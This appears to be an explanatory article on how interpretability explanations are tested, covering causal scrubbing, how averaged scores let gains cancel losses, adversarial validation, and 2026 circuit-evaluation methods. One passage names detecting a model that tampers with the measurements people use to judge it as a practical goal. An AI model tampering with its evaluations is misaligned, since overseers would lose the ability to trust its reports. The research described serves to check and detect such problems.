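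The details of a test can still greatly affect the result. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a sequence in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. Keeping every outgoing connection from a circuit's components, instead of only the connections selected for the circuit, raised measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The team also tested each circuit separately on groups of common and rare tokens. Testing groups separately can reveal gains in one group that offset losses in another, but not gains and losses that cancel within a group.

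Recent recommendations still rely on averages. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes two scores for whether a set of components causes a behavior. Sufficiency is the model's average performance when everything except those components is replaced, divided by its original average. Necessity is the share of average performance lost when those components are replaced. In the XOR example, the second bit would have a perfect sufficiency score of 0.5 / 0.5 = 1 but a necessity score of 1 − 0.5 / 0.5 = 0, which would expose the false hypothesis. The sum example could pass both tests, because replacing the first three numbers makes performance much worse and replacing the last leaves the average error unchanged. The survey also advises researchers to analyze the inputs that their chosen components explain poorly.

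*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) offers a statistical guarantee. The researcher specifies which inputs and interventions the test covers and scores each run from 0 to 1. The method then calculates a range that should contain the true average score and that stays valid even if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops early. For a 13-head indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small, it took 357 runs to certify an average recovery of at least 95%.

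This guarantee also concerns an average, so a recovery of 95% is compatible with complete failure on one prompt in twenty. Whether gains can cancel losses depends on the score the researcher chooses. If the score records only whether two outputs disagree in each run, errors on different inputs cannot offset each other, and an average disagreement of 5% means that at most 5% of runs disagree. In the circuit experiment, Asiaee limited each recovery score to between 0% and 100%, so an overshoot on one prompt could not make up for a shortfall on another. However, a circuit that greatly overshot on a prompt would still count as perfect on that prompt. If the score is the model's loss, rescaled to fit the range, gains and losses can still cancel. The one-term account of sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) would do perfectly on any of these scores, since scrubbing changes none of its outputs.

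## Letting an adversary choose the test, and what later users concluded

The one-term account of sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x) passes every comparison of outputs because the two omitted terms always cancel. An opponent who is free to add detail to the account can stop them from canceling. Suppose the opponent adds the second term but not the third. Scrubbing then keeps the second term tied to the reference input, while the third still comes from a random input, x′:

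sin(x) + sin(x) − sin(x′) = 2 sin(x) − sin(x′)

The result differs from the original output by sin(x) − sin(x′). If the inputs cover a full cycle evenly, each sine has a mean square of 0.5, so the mean squared difference rises from 0 to 1.

Redwood Research proposed this kind of check, called adversarial validation, and gave most of the credit to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI alignment. A researcher proposes a hypothesis, an adversary adds detail to it, and causal scrubbing tests both versions. If the score changes considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important. The adversary's version need not be a better explanation. In the sine example, also adding the third term would complete the explanation and return the difference to 0, so only the incomplete addition reveals the problem.

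### How a join works

The adversary adds detail through a join, which combines two hypotheses and allows a replacement only if both allow it. Equivalently, the experimenter can give the two interpretations the same shape, adding nodes that do nothing where necessary, and then label each node with both features. In the three-number example, node A represents whether the first number exceeds 3. If the adversary proposes that A represents whether that number is even, the joined node represents both facts. The experimenter can still replace a 5 with a 7 or a 9, but no longer with an 8.

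A join can only remove permitted swaps. If every swap that a hypothesis permits leaves the output unchanged, removing some of them changes nothing, so an exactly true hypothesis always survives. Redwood Research stated that adversarial validation solves all the counterexamples in its own writeup, and the arithmetic supports this:

| Example | Detail the adversary adds | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
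| Induction head that omits an inhibiting head | The inhibiting head | Logit of 10 | Logit of 7 |
| Noise in two separately drawn halves | Both halves come from one input | Loss of 0.5 | Loss of 1 |
| Hash game | The game mode matters | 2.625 points | 0.25 points |
| Parenthesis experiment 3c | All four parts come from one string | 84% recovered | 77% recovered |
| Parenthesis experiment 3d | Both parts come from one string | 81% recovered | 77% recovered |

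In the hash game, the added detail stops the experimenter from replacing a HARD input with an EASY one. The scrubbed model then gains nothing on HARD inputs, and its average returns to the original 0.25.

In the parenthesis experiments, the adversary turns 3c and 3d back into 3a, but the score changes only modestly. An adversary who tries many additions will find some that change the score this much by chance, so a practical version of the test would need a threshold or a second set of data.

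Adversarial validation also handles noise better than per-input comparison. If interference is the only error in the neuron that handles two features, the neuron's loss is the mean square of the interference. An added feature can restrict which inputs the interference comes from, but random sampling within each group preserves the interference's overall distribution, so the loss stays at 1 and the correct hypothesis passes.

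### The worst join and the worst replacement

Buck Shlegeris, one of the causal scrubbing authors, gave a different argument for a similar proposal in the comments on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*. If a hypothesis is true, any subset of the permitted swaps should be as harmless as the full set, so an experimenter could look for the subset that makes the hypothesis look worst. He thought this was equivalent to letting an adversary choose a second hypothesis and scrubbing the join of the two.

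Another commenter suggested a harsher test that does not correspond to a join. In this test, if a hypothesis treats several values as equivalent, the experimenter picks one and always substitutes it, instead of drawing at random. The two tests give different results on the post's two examples of cancellation.

In the XOR example, the model returns the first bit, and the false hypothesis is that only the second bit matters. The adversary can add the claim that the first bit matters when the second is 1. This claim rules out any change to the inputs 01 and 11, on which the model is wrong, but still allows swaps between 00 and 10.

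| Reference input | Label | Error with random swaps | Error under the worst join | Error if the first bit is always 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 01 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The join raises the loss from 0.5 to 0.75 by blocking the swaps that lowered the loss and keeping those that raised it. A fixed replacement leaves the average loss at 0.5, whichever value the experimenter picks. Each group contains one input labeled 0 and one labeled 1, so a constant answer is right for one and wrong for the other.

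The opposite happens with the model that adds 2 to a sum. Let f be the final number in the reference input and f′ its replacement, each either −1 or 1. The model's error is |2 + f′ − f|. Since f′ − f is never below −2, the absolute value signs make no difference, and the average error is:

2 + (average of f′) − (average of f)

Under any join, the experimenter still draws at random from groups of inputs, so f′ has the same average as f and the error stays at 2. A join that permits replacing −1 with 1, which raises the error, must also permit the reverse, which lowers it. With a fixed replacement, the experimenter can make only the first change. If the experimenter always substitutes 1, the average of f′ is 1 while the average of f is still 0, and the error rises to 3.

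The team behind the post replied that looking only at the worst experiment would avoid the failures in its main examples. This is true if the adversary may use both tests, but either test alone misses one of the examples. An adversary who could choose a different replacement for every reference input would catch both, raising the XOR loss to 1 and the sum's error to 3.

However, choosing replacements one by one brings back the problem with noise. In the two-feature neuron, the adversary could always pick an input with an interference of 2. The loss would rise from 1 to 4, and the correct hypothesis would fail. The team also noted that a maximum changes less smoothly than an average and probably reveals less about how wrong a hypothesis is.

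### Problems that adversaries do not solve

Redwood Research had considered whether causal scrubbing could check explanations of networks the way proof checkers such as Lean and Coq check mathematics. A valid proof stays valid whatever anyone adds to it, but the team thought of explanations of networks as defeasible, meaning that further arguments can overturn them. The team also suspected, but did not prove, that rejecting every false explanation is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves an NP-hard problem in time that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Adversarial validation is a weaker check, and its result depends on how well the adversary searches.

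The main technical gap is that the two sides can draw the network in incompatible ways, since both may rewrite it in any form that gives the same outputs. For example, one side might draw a computation as x² − y² and the other as (x + y)(x − y). The first graph has a node for x² but none for x + y, and the second has the reverse, so the two sides' features have no node in common. Redwood called this "a pretty bad problem" because rewriting seemed very important in practice. ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

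Adversarial validation also gives researchers no reason to be specific. The hypothesis that everything in the network matters still passes, because it permits no meaningful swaps and leaves the adversary nothing to add. A commenter on Redwood Research's main writeup called this the null hypothesis, meaning that we know nothing about the model. Researchers can therefore guard against the adversary by adding detail to a hypothesis until it no longer explains anything.

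Redwood tentatively proposed limiting how much a hypothesis may reduce the entropy, or randomness, of the scrubbed inputs. In the XOR example, the second-bit hypothesis leaves the first bit free, which gives one bit of entropy per run. The worst join leaves it free on half the inputs, for an average of half a bit, and the everything-matters hypothesis leaves none. A limit could exclude the everything-matters hypothesis, but the team had not worked out how to set one. The team also expected that people would by default be unable to understand explanations produced by this process, but hoped this would matter less if AI systems or other programs used the explanations instead.

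### Shlegeris's doubts about the scores

Shlegeris later described causal scrubbing as deriving one strong prediction from a hypothesis. Some researchers worried that the method was too strict, but Shlegeris replied that if a network had the proposed structure, the permitted swaps should not damage its performance.

Most scores are neither clear passes nor clear failures. In a comment on the main writeup a few months after publication, Shlegeris said that a score of around 95% would have suggested that an explanation was basically correct. But the experiments had often produced much lower scores, and it was unclear whether these explanations lacked only minor details or were too incomplete to be useful. Cancellation makes such scores harder to interpret, because a score of 80% could mean that scrubbing did 20 points of damage, or that it did 40 points of damage offset by 20 points of improvement.

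Shlegeris suggested using the score to search for explanations but judging them by whether they help with some further task. For example, a researcher might use an explanation to construct adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) or to distinguish between mechanisms the model uses. Similarly, developers train language models to predict text but judge them largely by whether they write plausible answers.

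Such a task would expose the false XOR hypothesis. If the model returned the second bit, it would be wrong on 10 and 11. A researcher who tried 10 as an adversarial example would find that the model gets it right, because the model is actually wrong on 01 and 11.

In a later review of the work, Shlegeris still considered the metric the most reasonable one available "by a pretty large margin". Shlegeris saw the main contribution as a set of negative results, which showed that explanations researchers had believed were substantially incomplete. These results led Redwood to abandon interpretability research a few months later, and Shlegeris was glad of the decision. By then Shlegeris thought that nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy, and that nobody was likely to. Shlegeris therefore thought that researchers who work with a model's internals should measure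 performance on practical problems, such as detecting when a model has tampered with the measurements that people use to judge it.

Shlegeris also thought that few people had built on causal scrubbing, partly because it is a nuisance to implement and makes explanations look bad. Someone who replied to the review agreed that low scores had discouraged adoption, but described the method as having had decent success on many toy and tiny models. The replier had tested explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic and found that they "held up quite well". Two other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to a pair of public interpretability challenges.

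Cancellation explains how false hypotheses pass, so it does little to weaken Redwood's negative results, where its hypotheses scored too low. It matters more for high scores. A small network that has mastered its task has little room to improve, so gains can hide only small losses, and high scores on such networks are fairly trustworthy. A language model makes many mistakes, so a high score on one would need more checking.

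### Current tests of circuits

Researchers still treat causal scrubbing as a standard, even when they use an easier test. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI on Python code, forcing most of the weights to be zero so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string, they searched for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15. They froze everything outside the circuit at its average activation over the training data. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar training loss.

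The team acknowledged that these circuits fall short of full causal scrubbing. Activations that supposedly had the same meaning were interchangeable on some tasks but not on others. In early experiments, replacing the activations outside the circuit with ones from random inputs was a much harder test than freezing them at their averages. The team argued that freezing rarely makes a circuit look better than it is, because unnatural activations should hurt performance much more often than they help. It also showed that disabling the circuit itself severely damages the model.

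Cancellation could still occur in this procedure. The target is an average, so a circuit with a loss of 0.30 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest would meet it. The search also favors dropping a part that inhibits the right answer, because this makes the circuit smaller and lowers its loss. That reduction in loss can offset the increase from leaving out a useful part. Disabling the circuit shows that its parts matter, but it doesn't rule out offsetting effects among the omitted parts.

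Gao and colleagues got stronger evidence by using a circuit to predict failures, much as Shlegeris had proposed. The circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from open brackets over the whole text, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average. The complete model did fail on long nested lists, and the same attack worked on ordinary models of similar ability.

*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also scores circuits by averages. It measures how much better the circuit performs than a fully mean-ablated model, averages this over the dataset, and divides by the same average for the original model. A circuit can therefore score a perfect 1 even if it does better than the original model on some inputs and worse on others.

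*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines whether circuits reproduce the full model's mistakes, which an average can hide. In one experiment, the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with constants chosen to bring the circuit's output probabilities as close as possible to the full model's. This improved agreement for some circuits that complete Python documentation, but large gaps remained for indirect object identification.

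### Adversarial ablations in 2026

Researchers now also use adversaries when searching for a network's mechanisms. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into many simple pieces. For each input, their method identifies the few pieces that the model needs. The model should still give the right output when any combination of the other pieces is removed. An earlier version of the method tested random combinations, removing pieces wholly or partly. The new version uses an adversary to search for the combinations that damage the output most.

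Both features of this test make it harder for errors to cancel. The goal is to preserve the original output on each input, so a gain on one input cannot make up for a loss on another. The adversary can also remove one of two offsetting pieces and leave the other. In the sine example, removing both omitted terms changes nothing, but removing only the second gives sin(x) − sin(x) = 0, which is wrong. But the search cannot try every combination, so it may miss the most damaging one.

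In a summary of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team reported that the adversary seemed important for finding the parts that really affect the output. They thought this cast some doubt on circuits found by most other methods, which often remove or resample parts without an adversary.

### Testing explanations by prediction

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested explanations by editing prompts instead of swapping activations. Their system, CHIVE, developed through a fellowship program at the AI company Anthropic, looks for unexpected behavior in a model's responses. An AI agent then investigates the cause by running 5 to 15 experiments in which it edits the prompt and measures how often the behavior occurs over 30 responses. In one case the model made a coding error, apparently because the names of a function's parameters misled it.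 If that explanation is correct, renaming the parameters should prevent the error. The paper states that these explanations concern the model's behavior, not its internal computation.

Karvonen and colleagues used the experiments to evaluate three tools that read a model's activations. Another AI agent had to predict whether a given edit would change the behavior. Agents with the tools did no better than agents that saw only the transcript. The team concluded that causal claims based on such tools should be treated as only suggestive, but noted that most of the behaviors they studied were simpler than those in Anthropic's own safety evaluations.

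Each CHIVE question concerns one edit to one prompt, so an increase in the behavior on one prompt cannot hide a decrease on another. Opposing effects within a prompt can still cancel. If an edit removes one cause of a behavior and strengthens another, the behavior's frequency may stay the same, and the edited feature will appear to have had no influence. Averaging can also hide what the tools contribute. In the coding example, one tool's output helped the agent predict correctly, but in other cases the tools missed the relevant information or misled the agent, which offset such successes.
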